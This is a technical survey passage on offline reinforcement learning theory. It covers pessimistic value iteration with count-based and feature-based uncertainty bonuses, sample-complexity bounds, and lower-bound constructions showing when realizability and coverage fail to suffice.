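A penalty on distance from the behavior policy doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, and the limit theorem for IQL treats a one-in-a-billion action the same as a common one. An uncertainty bonus, which the learner subtracts from each value estimate to allow for statistical error, avoids both problems. It is called a bonus because agents in online learning add the same quantity to encourage exploration. In problems with few states or known linear structure, the bonus can provably bound the error at every state-action pair.

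### VI-LCB: a bonus from counts

In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues extended the lower-bound rule for bandits to problems with many steps. Their algorithm, value iteration with lower confidence bounds (VI-LCB), estimates rewards and transition probabilities by their frequencies in the data and repeats the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow \hat r(s,a)-b(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)\leftarrow\max_a Q(s,a).$$

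For rewards between 0 and 1, the bonus for a pair with $m(s,a)$ recorded visits is

$$b(s,a)=V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{L}{\max(m(s,a),1)}},\qquad L=2000\,\log\frac{2(T+1)|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{\delta},$$

where $T=\log n/(1-\gamma)$ is the number of rounds. Each round uses a separate part of the data, which keeps its estimates independent of the values from earlier rounds. A round changes the value and policy in a state only if the value goes up.

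Let $C^*$ be the coverage coefficient of an optimal policy $\pi^*$. With $\delta=1/n$, the expected suboptimality satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\big]\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5\,n}}$$

up to logarithms. The proof bounds the loss by twice the total bonus that $\pi^*$ would collect, plus a small term for stopping after $T$ rounds. The total bonus is easy to estimate. If each part holds $m$ transitions, single-policy coverage implies that the optimal action in state $s$ appears about $m\,d^*(s)/C^*$ times or more, where $d^*(s)$ is the share of time that $\pi^*$ spends in $s$. The average bonus along $\pi^*$ is then at most about

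$$\sum_s d^*(s)\,V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{L\,C^*}{m\,d^*(s)}}\ \le\ V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{L\,|\mathcal{S}|\,C^*}{m}} .$$

Summing over the effective horizon multiplies this by $1/(1-\gamma)$, and splitting the data makes $m$ roughly $(1-\gamma)n$. Of the five powers of $1-\gamma$ under the square root, two come from the range of the values, two from the accumulation over steps and one from the splitting. The bound depends only logarithmically on the number of actions, because $\pi^*$ uses one action per state.

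VI-LCB's constants are chosen for the proof and are too large for practical use. With 25 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and a million transitions, the algorithm splits the data into about 1,380 parts of about 720 transitions each, one per round. $L$ is about 53,000, so even a state-action pair that filled a whole part would have a bonus of more than eight times $V_{\max}$. No value rises above its initial value of zero, and the algorithm returns its initial policy, which picks the most common action in each state. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that the splitting is unnecessary in practice. Its purpose is to remove a factor of $|\mathcal{S}|$ from the sample size in the theorem.

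### From expert data to mixed data

If $C^*=1$, the data are exactly the optimal policy's own visits, and imitation should work well. For $C^*$ within about $1/n$ of 1, the VI-LCB bound improves to

$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,n},$$

so doubling the data halves the loss instead of dividing it by 1.4. This fast rate is typical of imitation, where the learner goes wrong mainly in states that the data miss. In a one-step problem, a state with probability $p$ is missing from $n$ samples with probability at most $e^{-pn}$. Its expected contribution to the loss, $p\,e^{-pn}$, never exceeds $1/(en)$, so all the states together contribute at most $|\mathcal{S}|/(en)$.

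For one-step problems with at least two states, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a bound that covers the whole range of data:

$$\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|(C^*-1)}{n}}+\frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{n}.$$

With 100 states and 10,000 samples, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 0.01 for pure expert data, 0.02 at $C^*=1.01$ and 0.11 at $C^*=2$. No algorithm can improve on it in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors, and the lower-bound rule achieves it without knowing $C^*$. Copying the most common action in each state can do much worse. For any $C^*$ between 1 and 2, there is a problem where that policy loses at least $C^*-1$ even with unlimited data, because the behavior policy can choose well overall but pick the wrong action most of the time in a few states.

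In problems with many steps, the lower bound for any algorithm contains $C^*-1$, while the upper bound for VI-LCB contains $C^*$ except when $C^*$ is very close to 1. At $C^*=1.01$, this difference alone separates the bounds by a factor of 10. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that VI-LCB is optimal there. This is hard to prove because, although an action with many more visits automatically wins in a one-step problem, the comparison between actions in a longer problem also depends on estimated future values. They confirmed the conjecture only for a simple example with a fixed number of steps.

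### The optimal sample size

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed the excess powers of the horizon. Their version of VI-LCB reuses all the data in every round and replaces the count-based bonus with one that depends on variance. For a loss of at most $\epsilon$, it needs about

$$n\approx\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2}$$

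transitions, up to logarithms. They also prove a matching lower bound, stated with a slightly smaller "clipped" coefficient that can replace $C^*$ in the formula. For problems with $H$ steps whose transition probabilities can change from step to step, the optimal number is $H^4|\mathcal{S}|C^*/\epsilon^2$.

The table compares three results for 25 states, $C^*=2$, $\gamma=0.99$ and a target loss of 10 on returns of up to 100. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

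| Method | Required transitions | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| VI-LCB with the count-based bonus | $\dfrac{\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2}$ | 5 billion |
| Pessimistic Q-learning with variance reduction | $\dfrac{\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}+\dfrac{\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert C^*}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon}$ | 500 million |
| VI-LCB with the variance-based bonus | $\dfrac{\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$ | 500,000 |

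The second method is optimal only once its first term dominates, which requires $\epsilon\le1-\gamma$. In the example, this means a loss below 0.01 and a dataset of about 500 billion transitions. Li and colleagues proved that this "burn-in" is unnecessary, with a formula that holds at every level of accuracy. Their result doesn't prove the conjecture about nearly expert data, because the formula still depends on $C^*$ instead of $C^*-1$.

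The variance-based bonus helps because the range of future values is often a poor guide to their randomness. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, give its form for problems with $H$ steps as roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r+\hat V(s'))}{m}}+\frac{H}{m},$$

compared with $H/\sqrt m$ for the count-based bonus. Suppose $H=100$, a pair has 10,000 visits, and the value after it varies with a standard deviation of 1. Without logarithms, the count-based bonus is 1 and the variance-based one is 0.02.

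The reduction in the penalty grows over a whole trajectory. The expected one-step variances along a policy add up to the variance of its total return, which is at most $H^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the standard deviations then add up to at most $H^{1.5}$, whereas using the full range $H$ at every step gives $H^2$.

Yin and colleagues also describe a bound that adapts to the problem. Let $K$ be the number of recorded trajectories, $d^*_h$ and $\mu_h$ the visit probabilities of the optimal and behavior policies at step $h$, and $\mu_{\min}$ the smallest positive value of $\mu_h$. With enough trajectories, the loss is at most on the order of

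$$\sum_{h}\sum_{s,a}d^*_h(s,a)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r_h+V^*_{h+1}(s'))}{K\,\mu_h(s,a)}}+\frac{H^3}{K\,\mu_{\min}} .$$

The first term vanishes in a deterministic environment, so the loss there falls as $1/K$. But with $H=100$, $\mu_{\min}=0.001$ and a million trajectories, the second term is 1,000, which is ten times the highest possible return.

If the data miss some actions of the optimal policy, the theorem still holds with an extra term. In the analysis, any state-action pair missing from the data leads to an imaginary state with no further reward, and the extra term is the expected number of steps the optimal policy would spend in that state. More data from the same behavior policy can't remove this term if that policy never takes the missing actions.

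These optimality results assume that the data cover a good policy. Yin and colleagues cite a result that, without such an assumption, choosing bandit arms by sample mean, lower confidence bound or upper confidence bound is optimal in the worst case. Lower bounds do better when the data include many pulls of the good arms, while upper bounds can do better when the behavior policy rarely pulled them.

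### PEVI: from counts to directions

Counts are useless when almost every state is new. Jin and colleagues replaced them with directions in a feature space. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), is for problems with $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Each state-action pair has a known feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ with $d$ coordinates and length at most 1. In a linear MDP, there are unknown vectors $\theta_h$ and $\mu_h(s')$ such that

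$$R_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h,\qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s').$$

For any function $V$ of the next state, the expected reward plus next value is therefore linear in the features:

$$R_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]=\phi(s,a)^\top\Big(\theta_h+\sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')V(s')\Big).$$

PEVI works backward from the last step, starting with $\hat V_{H+1}=0$. At step $h$ it fits a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients:

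$$\hat w_h=\arg\min_w\ \sum_{i=1}^K\Big(r_h^i+\hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i)-\phi(s_h^i,a_h^i)^\top w\Big)^2+\|w\|^2 .$$

The solution is

$$\hat w_h=\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^K\phi(s_h^i,a_h^i)\big(r_h^i+\hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i)\big),\qquad \Lambda_h=I+\sum_{i=1}^K\phi(s_h^i,a_h^i)\,\phi(s_h^i,a_h^i)^\top .$$

The matrix $\Lambda_h$ records how much data there is in each direction, and it gives the quadratic bonus

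$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)} .$$

PEVI sets $\hat Q_h=\phi^\top\hat w_h-\Gamma_h$, clips it to $[0, H-h+1]$, and takes the highest-valued action in each state. The square root in $\Gamma_h$ is the posterior standard deviation of the prediction if the coefficients have a standard normal prior and the labels have noise of variance 1.

Consider two features and 99 recorded samples at some step, all with features $(1,0)$. Then $\Lambda_h$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1.

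| Features of the action | Bonus |
|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, the recorded direction | $0.10\,\beta$ |
| $(0.99,\,0.1)$, close to it | $0.14\,\beta$ |
| $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the diagonal | $0.71\,\beta$ |
| $(0,1)$, the unrecorded direction | $\beta$ |

The action with features $(0.99,0.1)$ never occurs in the data, but its bonus is small because the linear model generalizes from similar actions. A count-based bonus would treat the action as completely unknown. In a tabular problem, each state-action pair has its own coordinate, so data on one pair gives no information about another, and the quadratic bonus reduces to $\beta/\sqrt{m+1}$ for a pair with $m$ visits.

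### Why the loss is at most twice the bonus

Write $q_h(s,a)=R_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{h+1}(s')]$ for the quantity that the regression at step $h$ tries to learn. The statistical part of the proof shows that, with probability at least $1-\xi$,

$$\big|\phi(s,a)^\top\hat w_h-q_h(s,a)\big|\le\Gamma_h(s,a)$$

for all states, actions and steps at once. The rest requires no probability. Subtracting the bonus gives $\hat Q_h\le q_h$. Clipping at zero does no harm, because $q_h$ is never negative.

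An induction from the last step backward now shows that the estimate is a lower bound on what the learned policy $\hat\pi$ earns. After the last step both are zero. If $\hat V_{h+1}\le V^{\hat\pi}_{h+1}$ in every state, then

$$\hat Q_h\ \le\ q_h=R_h+\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{h+1}]\ \le\ R_h+\mathbb{E}[V^{\hat\pi}_{h+1}]=Q^{\hat\pi}_h .$$

Evaluating both ends at the action that $\hat\pi$ takes gives $\hat V_h\le V^{\hat\pi}_h$, which completes the induction.

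The estimate is also not too low, since $\hat Q_h\ge q_h-2\Gamma_h$. The regression can be too low by one bonus, and PEVI subtracts another. Take any comparison policy $\pi$. Because $\hat V_h(s)$ is the highest estimated value in state $s$,

$$V^\pi_h(s)-\hat V_h(s)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi_h(s,a)-\hat Q_h(s,a)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[V^\pi_{h+1}(s')-\hat V_{h+1}(s')+2\Gamma_h(s,a)\big].$$

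Applying this repeatedly until the last step, and using the lower bound at the first step, gives the theorem:

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1)+\dots+\Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\Big].$$

This is the same argument as for the two bandit arms in the first section, except that the bonuses along the comparison policy replace the comparison arm's half-width.

The theorem does not assume coverage, though its bound is large if the data cover $\pi$ poorly. It also holds when the data collector chooses actions based on earlier trajectories, as long as each reward and next state follow the true probabilities given the current state and action. This condition is weaker than the usual assumption of independent transitions.

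### How large the guarantee is

For a linear MDP, Jin and colleagues set

$$\beta=c\,d\,H\sqrt{\log(2dHK/\xi)},$$

where $c$ is an unspecified constant. Suppose $c=1$ in the two-feature example, with $H=10$ and $\xi=0.05$. Then $\beta$ is about 67, so even in the recorded direction the bonus is 6.7, while no return can exceed 10. For a comparison policy that uses only this direction, the bound on the total loss is 134. Reducing it to 1 would take about 3.5 million trajectories.

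Part of $\beta$ comes from reusing data. The labels at step $h$ contain $\hat V_{h+1}$, which depends on the same trajectories, so the error bound has to hold for every value function that PEVI could produce. Using separate trajectories for each step reduces the factor $d$ to $\sqrt d$, but leaves only $K/H$ trajectories per step, which adds a factor of $\sqrt H$. Splitting the data therefore gives a tighter bound if there are more features than steps.

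Jin and colleagues also prove that every algorithm, on some linear MDP and dataset, loses at least a constant times

$$\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sqrt{\phi(s_h,a_h)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s_h,a_h)}\Big].$$

In the hard problems, the first action leads with some probability to a state with reward 1 at every later step, and otherwise to one with reward 0, so the learner has to tell two similar probabilities apart. PEVI's bound is this sum times $2\beta$. It depends on the data in the right way, but a gap of about a factor of $dH$ remains.

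A variance-weighted version narrows the gap by dividing each squared error in the regression by an estimate of the label's variance, so that noisy transitions count for less. In Yin and colleagues' version, the factor $dH$ becomes $\sqrt d$, with the variances inside the matrix. However, their theorem adds a term of $2H^4\sqrt d/K$, which for $H=100$ and $d=10$ stays above the highest possible return until there are more than 6 million trajectories. It also assumes that the behavior policy covers every direction in feature space. PEVI's own theorem covers the two-feature dataset, but this one would not, because that dataset has no samples in the second direction.

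Even PEVI may require more coverage of the comparison policy than necessary. Jiang and Xie point out that the data must cover every direction the policy visits, not just its average feature vector. Suppose the policy takes actions with features $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0.6,-0.8)$ equally often. The bonus at their average, $(0.6,0)$, would be only $0.06\beta$ in the example, but PEVI subtracts $0.80\beta$ for each action. The linear version of PSPI, which subtracts no bonus at individual state-action pairs, requires the data to cover only the average.

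### The bonus leaves the linear class

Bellman completeness was enough for fitted Q-iteration because the labels in each round came from a function in the class. PEVI's labels come from $\phi^\top\hat w_h-\Gamma_h$, and the bonus $\Gamma_h$ isn't linear in the features. In the two-feature example, a linear function equal to $0.1\beta$ at $(1,0)$ and $\beta$ at $(0,1)$ would be $0.78\beta$ on the diagonal, but the bonus there is $0.71\beta$. Completeness guarantees that the update of a linear function is linear, but not that the update of a linear function minus a square root is. If that update isn't linear, the next regression can be wrong by more than its bonus, and the induction fails.

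The usual solution is to assume that the update of *every* function is linear in the features, whether or not the function itself is. Jiang and Xie show that this is equivalent to assuming a linear MDP. The formula for $R_h+\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ above shows that a linear MDP satisfies the assumption. For the converse, updating the function that is zero everywhere gives the reward, so the reward must be linear. Updating the function that is 1 at a single state $s'$ and zero elsewhere gives the reward plus a multiple of $P(s'\mid s,a)$, so that probability must be linear too.

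Linear Bellman completeness is much weaker than the linear MDP assumption. For example, suppose all rewards are zero, the transitions are arbitrary, and there is one indicator feature per action, regardless of state. The linear class then contains every function of the action alone. The Bellman update turns any such function into a constant, which is also in the class, so completeness holds even though the features don't describe the transitions at all. Jiang and Xie use this example to correct a published claim that completeness of a linear class implies a linear MDP.

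### What linear Bellman completeness allows

*The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gives the first single-policy guarantee that needs only linear Bellman completeness. One part of its polynomial-time algorithm proposes a policy, and another finds the lowest value for that policy that is consistent with the data, instead of subtracting a bonus.

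This requires linear updates under the proposed policy, but the definition of completeness only guarantees them when the policy is greedy for the function being updated. Requiring linear updates under all policies would imply a linear MDP whenever each state has at least two distinct feature vectors. Golowich and Moitra prove that completeness does imply linear updates under every linear policy, meaning one that picks the action with the highest $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$ for some fixed vector $\theta$. It doesn't imply them under the softmax policies of earlier algorithms, which choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value, so Golowich and Moitra designed the algorithm around linear policies.

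They also allow completeness to hold only approximately. The inherent Bellman error $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between the update of a linear function and the nearest linear function. For any comparison policy $\pi$, the expected loss is at most

$$C_\pi^{\mathrm{lin}}\cdot\mathrm{poly}(d,H)\cdot\Big(\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big),$$

where $C_\pi^{\mathrm{lin}}$ measures how well the data cover the policy's average feature vector at each step, a weaker requirement than PEVI's. The polynomial is unspecified, so the theorem establishes that learning is feasible without saying how much data a given problem needs.

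Because the loss scales with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, an inherent error of $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ can leave a loss on the order of 0.01 even with unlimited data, ignoring other factors. When the data cover the whole state space, the loss of ordinary value iteration grows only in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Golowich and Moitra show that no algorithm can avoid the square root under single-policy coverage, even with two features, two steps and four actions.

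The proof of the lower bound uses the fact that linear policies can be brittle. Suppose two actions have features $(1,\,1-\varepsilon/2)$ and $(-1,\,1+\varepsilon/2)$, and the data reveal only the reward coefficient of the second feature, which is 1. A policy based on this coefficient alone takes the second action to gain $\varepsilon$ over the first. If the unknown coefficient of the first feature is also 1, that policy earns only $\varepsilon/2$, while choosing between the actions at random earns 1 on average. Adding random noise to $\theta$ makes the policy less sensitive to small differences, but in other problems the noise lowers the return, and the best compromise is noise of size about $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The comparison policy in the lower bound is not optimal, and the paper leaves open whether the loss could be proportional to $\varepsilon$ when the data cover an optimal policy.

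## Counterexamples: problems where a correct function class and good data are not enough

Outside the tabular setting, the guarantees so far have needed Bellman completeness or the stronger linear MDP assumption. In supervised learning, it is enough for the function class to contain the true function and for the data to cover the inputs. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that the corresponding conditions in offline reinforcement learning, realizability and a bounded coverage coefficient, are not enough. A proof came two years later, after several weaker results.

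The two-state example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy doesn't settle the question, because it defeats only one algorithm. A learner that minimized the Bellman error directly would find the correct answer there. An information-theoretic lower bound applies to every algorithm, whatever its computing power. To prove one, theorists construct two problems that generate almost the same data but call for different decisions. Suppose action 1 is better by $\Delta$ in problem A, action 2 is better by $\Delta$ in problem B, and the distributions of the two datasets have total variation distance $D$. The learner's probability of choosing action 2 can differ by at most $D$ between the problems, so its two error probabilities add up to at least $1-D$. In at least one problem, its expected loss is therefore at least

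$$\frac{\Delta}{2}(1-D).$$

### Data in every feature direction

The simplest construction has two states and one feature. State A leads to state B with reward 0, and B leads back to itself with an unknown reward $r$ at every step. The feature is $\gamma$ at A and 1 at B, so the true value function is linear with coefficient $\theta=r/(1-\gamma)$. The data contain only the transition from A to B. In supervised learning this would be good data, since there is only one feature direction and the data cover it. But the only equation the learner gets is

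$$\gamma\theta=0+\gamma\cdot\theta,$$

which every $\theta$ satisfies. Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020), in *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting*, add a second action at A that leads to a third state with its own unknown reward. The learner then has to guess between the actions, even with infinite data, and at $\gamma=0.99$ a wrong guess can cost the entire return of 99. Completeness fails in this example. The update of the function with coefficient $\theta$ is $\gamma\theta$ at A and $r+\gamma\theta$ at B, and no linear function takes both values unless $\theta$ is already correct.

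Their note simplifies an earlier construction for problems with $H$ steps. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove that evaluating a policy can take on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples, even when the value of every policy is linear in $d$ known features and the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible.

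This example has 20 features and 10 steps. Each step has ten ordinary states and one special state. From an ordinary state, action 1 leads to the next special state and action 2 leads to the next ordinary state in the same column. From a special state, both actions lead to the next special state. Each ordinary state-action pair has its own feature coordinate. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the ten action-1 coordinate vectors, divided by $\sqrt{10}$ to give it length 1. The data are uniform over the ordinary pairs and never include the special state, where the agent starts.

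If the estimates for action 1 are too high by $e$ in all ordinary states, the linear prediction for the special state is too high by $\sqrt{10}\,e$. That prediction is the label for action 1 in every ordinary state one step earlier, so the error grows by a factor of about 3.2 per step and 100,000 over ten steps. In the data, all rewards are zero until the last step, where they are $+1$ or $-1$ with a mean of either 0 or 0.00001. Every policy earns 0 if the mean is 0, and 1 if the mean is 0.00001. Telling the two cases apart takes on the order of ten billion samples. A single observed reward in the starting state would also distinguish them, since it is 0 in the first case and about 0.68 in the second.

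The result also holds for policy learning, as well as evaluation, if the agent can first choose between a sure reward of 0.5 and entering this problem. But in both constructions the data leave out states that the policy visits, so the coverage coefficient is infinite. The constructions show that covering feature directions is not enough for bootstrapping, but they do not settle Chen and Jiang's conjecture.

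### Choosing the data in advance

Both problems have few states, and a dataset covering all of them would make learning easy. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proves that in other problems no choice of data helps. A designer chooses which policies to run, knowing the whole family of problems but not which one the learner will face. The learner gets the exact reward and transition probabilities at every state-action pair those policies can reach, as if it had infinite data there.

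In the starting state, the agent can take a safe action worth 0.5 or choose any vector $a$ from the positive part of the $d$-dimensional unit ball. Choosing $a$ leads to a second state, which offers the same vectors, with probability $\min(a^\top w/\gamma,\,1)$, where $w$ is a hidden unit vector, and otherwise ends the episode. In one version, $a$ also earns a reward of $\max(a^\top w-\gamma,\,0)$, and in the other it earns nothing. The optimal Q-function for the vector actions is $a^\top w$ in the first version and 0 in the second, so it is linear in both.

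The rewards differ only for vectors within a small angle of $w$, about 8 degrees at $\gamma=0.99$. For all other vectors, the coefficient vectors $w$ and 0 both satisfy the observed Bellman equations, as every $\theta$ did in the two-state example. The transition probabilities reveal $w$, but the designer had to choose the data before knowing $w$. To cover every possible $w$ with $d=21$, the data would need more than 200 billion different actions. An online agent needs only 22 policies, because it can work out $w$ from the first few transitions and then try it.

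This bound grows exponentially with the number of features and depends on the infinite horizon. With $H$ steps and exact feedback, $dH$ well-chosen state-action pairs determine all the values. The bound also doesn't settle the conjecture, because no data distribution has a bounded coverage coefficient for this family. Golowich and Moitra also note that the problems of Wang and colleagues and of Zanette are far from complete. The inherent Bellman error of these problems stays above a fixed constant, so a guarantee that allows for small violations of completeness would be uninformative for them.

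### Bounded coverage and hidden groups of states

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved the conjecture that a correct function class and good data coverage are not enough. They constructed a family of problems in which the function class has two members and contains the Q-function of every policy, and the coverage coefficient is at most 16 for all policies. Any algorithm still needs at least on the order of $S^{1/3}$ samples, where $S$ is the number of states.

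The only real decision comes at the start. Action 1 leads to a state W with a known reward. Action 2 leads to a random member of a "planted" subset of a large set of intermediate states. A planted state leads to X, with reward 1, or to Y, with reward 0. The other intermediate states, which no policy can reach, lead to Y or to a state Z. W, X, Y and Z repeat their rewards forever. The problems fall into two groups:

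| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Long-run reward per step after action 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Better first action | 1 | 2 |

Action 1 is worth the equivalent of 3/8 per step in both groups, so the learner has to find out how often planted states lead to X. The data sample all intermediate states evenly. In both groups, 1/8 of the recorded transitions from these states lead to X, 1/2 to Y and 3/8 to Z, so counting outcomes doesn't help. The data include no transitions from Z, so Z's reward never appears. This doesn't affect the coverage coefficient, because no policy reaches Z.

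The learner could solve the problem if it could identify the planted states. The function class doesn't help with this, because planted and unplanted states have the same value in every problem. The recorded transitions from the start lead to planted states, but this helps only if the same state also appears elsewhere in the data with its own next state. Such repeats are rare until the number of samples approaches $\sqrt S$, although the proven bound only covers sample sizes up to about $S^{1/3}/20$. Within that limit, the total variation distance between the average datasets of the two groups is at most 1/2, and the formula for the expected loss then gives at least $\gamma^2/(32(1-\gamma))$ on some problem, or about 3% of the highest possible return.

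If the states are black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, $S$ is about $10^{30}$ and $S^{1/3}/20$ is about 500 million. The construction also works with three steps, so it does not require a long horizon. The two candidate functions can serve as features, so the bound also holds for linear functions with only two features.

Foster and colleagues call the cause over-coverage. If the data contained only reachable states, every recorded intermediate state would be planted and a few dozen transitions would be enough. Che gives the example of a cleaning robot whose dataset includes scenes of it standing on a shelf it could never reach by itself.

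### Data that a policy collected

Real logs come from running policies, so they can't contain unreachable states. Foster and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for data drawn from a mixture of the distributions that policies produce at particular steps. The number of samples is at least on the order of

$$\min\Big\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\ 2^{C/32},\ 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\Big\},$$

where $C\ge64$ bounds the coverage coefficient.

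The construction stacks several layers of planted and unplanted states. Unplanted states now lead to the planted states of the next layer, and only those in the last layer can lead to Z. Every state is reachable, but the probability of reaching Z halves with each added layer. Z can therefore be so rare that its reward almost certainly never appears in the data, even though the coverage coefficient stays bounded. Without that reward, the learner can't evaluate the last layer, and so it can't evaluate the earlier layers either.

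This bound is much weaker when coverage is good. The middle term is only 4 at $C=64$ but reaches a million at $C=640$. The theorem rules out a guarantee that is polynomial in $C$ and the horizon and independent of $S$, but it doesn't show that datasets with a small coverage coefficient are hard.

### Merged states and whole trajectories

Foster and colleagues left open whether complete trajectories would help. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, answered this for policy evaluation, where the function class contains the Q-function of a given policy and the learner only has to estimate that policy's return.

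If no function in the class distinguishes two states, and the state space is so large that no state appears twice, the learner can do little except treat them as one. Merging such states gives a smaller model, whose transition probabilities are averages weighted by the data. Jia and colleagues prove that the coverage coefficient $\bar C$ of this merged model determines how much data evaluation needs in the worst case. For an error of $\varepsilon$, any algorithm needs at least about $\bar C/\varepsilon$ samples, and an existing algorithm needs at most on the order of

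$$\frac{\bar C\,H^6\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

That algorithm compares candidate functions in pairs. For each pair, it merges states if each function gives them nearly the same value, then estimates the Bellman error as if each merged group were a single state in a small table.

The coefficient $\bar C$ can be far larger than the ordinary coverage coefficient. In one example, there are three kinds of state at each step, and the function class cannot represent any difference between kinds 1 and 2. The policy to be evaluated moves from kind 1 to kind 2, then to kind 3, where it stays. The behavior policy usually takes a different action, which halves the frequency of kinds 1 and 2 at every step but keeps kind 1 much more common than kind 2. Averaged over the data, the evaluated policy therefore appears likely to stay in the merged group of kinds 1 and 2 at each step. With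 30 steps, this apparent probability is at least 29/32 per step, so the policy appears to have at least a 2.6% chance of being in the group at step 30. At most one recorded state in a billion at that step belongs to the group, so $\bar C$ is at least 28 million. The policy has actually left the group by step 3, and its ordinary coverage coefficient grows only as $H^3$.

A learner with complete trajectories could defeat this construction by looking two steps ahead and seeing the policy leave the group. Jia and colleagues prevent this by repeating every step $K$ times. In the added copies, action 1 keeps the current state and action 2 replaces it with a fresh draw from the data distribution at that step. The behavior policy chooses each action with probability 1/2. With $K=21$, the chance that a step passes without a fresh draw is about one in a million, so a trajectory gives almost no more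 information than separate transitions. The change at most doubles the coverage coefficient, and evaluation still requires a number of trajectories exponential in $H$.

This theorem covers only policy evaluation. Jia and colleagues leave open whether it extends to policy learning, though Che lists the result as ruling out policy learning.

Trajectories do help under a stronger condition on the function class. Tkachuk and Weisz (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, assume that every policy's value is linear in $d$ known features and that the data cover all policies. Under these assumptions, the number of complete trajectories needed to learn a near-optimal policy is at most polynomial in $d$, $H$ and the coverage coefficient, regardless of the number of states. Their proof approximates the problem by a linear MDP that skips some states. Trajectories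 make this possible because they record the rewards collected along the way, so the learner can bootstrap from a later state.

Che gives the requirement as about $C^4H^7d^4/\epsilon^2$ trajectories. For $C=16$, two features, three steps and a target loss of 0.1, this is more than 200 billion, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the three-step version of Foster and colleagues' problem, about a hundred trajectories that begin with action 2 would be enough, because the learner could count how many end in X. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient.

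### Assumptions that restore learnability

The planted-subset problem satisfies realizability and coverage, so any further condition that makes learning possible must fail there.

| Added condition | Why it fails in the planted-subset problem |
|---|---|
| Bellman completeness | Updating a group 1 function in a group 2 problem gives planted states three times the value of unplanted ones, so the class needs a separate function for each possible planted subset |
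| Density-ratio realizability: a second class contains the ratio of the policy's visits to the data | The ratio is zero on unplanted states, so this class also needs a function for each subset |
| Pushforward coverage: $P(s'\mid s,a)/\mu(s')$ is bounded for all states and actions | Unplanted states lead to Z, which is missing from the data |
| Deterministic transitions | Planted states lead to X or Y at random |

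The number of possible subsets grows exponentially with $S$, so its logarithm, which enters the upper bounds, grows in proportion to $S$, and a larger function class does not avoid the lower bound. Deterministic transitions help because they remove the variance that distorts the direct Bellman-error loss. The constructions of Amortila and colleagues and Wang and colleagues described above have deterministic transitions, so they couldn't have proved the conjecture.

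Completeness can also be relaxed for evaluation. Jia and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zanette that uses a number $\beta$ to measure violations of completeness, with $\beta=0$ for a complete class. Given realizability and coverage, evaluation remains feasible for any $\beta<1$. But *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves a lower bound showing that completeness doesn't always suffice for policy learning with general function classes under single-policy coverage.

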